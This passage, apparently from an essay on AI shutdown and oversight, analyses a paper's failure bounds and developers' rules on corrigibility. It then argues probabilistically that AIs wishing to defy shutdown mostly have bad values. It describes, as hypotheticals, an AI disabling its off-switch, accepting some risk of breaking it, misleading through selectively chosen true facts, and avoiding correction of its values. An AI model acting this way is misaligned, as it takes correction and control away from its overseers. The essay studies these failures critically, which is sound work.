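The guarantee weakens gradually if the AI learns its goals imperfectly. The paper's bound on the chance of a failure is C · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where ε_ctrl measures how far the AI's planning falls short of the best plan, ε_model is the largest error in its learned scores across all possible situations, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is about 0.117, so if both errors are 0.1, the chance of a failure in one round is at most about 6 percent. That is reassuring if the errors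 are that small, but developers can measure a model's errors only in the situations they test, and the dangerous errors may occur in other situations. The paper extends its guarantee to many rounds and to AIs that create other AIs, again with a bound on the chance of a violation.

The five goals leave some familiar gaps. The AI with twenty facts could still mention only the three most reassuring, since each is true. The fourth goal includes a measure of whether somebody *could* still press the switch. It is good that an honest warning doesn't change that measure, but a misleading selection of facts doesn't change it either.

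Because the weights are finite, outside the simple game the AI would also accept a small chance of violating one goal to gain on another. It loses 150 on the second goal if it breaks the switch, so, ignoring the fourth goal, it would accept up to a 13 percent chance of breaking the switch to gain 20 on the task. Larger weights would reduce the risk it accepts but make it more reluctant to do anything near the switch, as a strict duty would.

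The fourth goal can also discourage the AI from changing its own values or getting a human to change them. This protects the ranking if the AI wants to escape it. But if the designers chose the wrong weights, they would want the AI to tell them, and this part of the goal could give it a reason not to.

### What developers ask of their models

Companies that train language models now write down how they want the models to treat oversight, and they appeal both to the models' fallibility and to something like a duty. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should generally avoid undermining human oversight, even when this conflicts with its other ethical judgments. The stated reason is that training is still imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct this. Claude may disagree openly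 and decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it must not resist shutdown by lying, sabotage or copying itself elsewhere.

Anthropic doesn't want this commitment to depend on Claude doubting its own judgment, because an AI that defers only because it is unsure will stop deferring when it becomes sure, as the off-switch game shows. A clever argument might make it sure.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to pursue self-preservation, shutdown avoidance or resource accumulation as ends in themselves. That wording rules out an AI that values survival for its own sake, but not the coffee machine, which disables its switch only as a means to an end. The Spec has to exclude the machine through other rules, such as the one that models should stay within the scope of action they have agreed with the user.

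The main objection to such rules is that an AI with good values should sometimes refuse. Suppose a corrupt engineer presses the switch to stop the AI from warning the school about the sinking ground. A good person in the AI's position would give the warning first. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that its rule will sometimes prevent Claude from doing the right thing, and that the resulting loss may not be small.

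Distinguishing between refusing to act and refusing to stop answers part of the objection. An AI that won't help the engineer forge a safety report can do nothing, and its operators can still switch it off, whereas an AI that refuses to stop takes that decision away from them.

Barrington argues that if an AI concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people, it is much more likely that something is wrong with the AI than that it has reasoned correctly from good values. The same reasoning applies, less dramatically, to an AI that wants to defy a shutdown. Suppose 1 AI in 20 has bad values that nobody has detected. AIs with good values want to defy a shutdown in 1 percent of cases, and those with bad values want to in 50 percent. Then about 72 percent of the AIs that want to defy a shutdown have bad values. A rule that let an AI refuse whenever it was convinced it should would therefore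 mostly benefit AIs with bad values.

This calculation may not persuade an AI with bad values, since the AI would find nothing wrong with itself by its own standards. The calculation is more useful to the people who write the rules, and it gives an AI with good values a reason to accept those rules. The result also depends on how well developers can check an AI's values. If only 1 AI in 1,000 had undetected bad values, such AIs would make up about 5 percent of those that wanted to refuse, and the case for letting an AI refuse would be much stronger.
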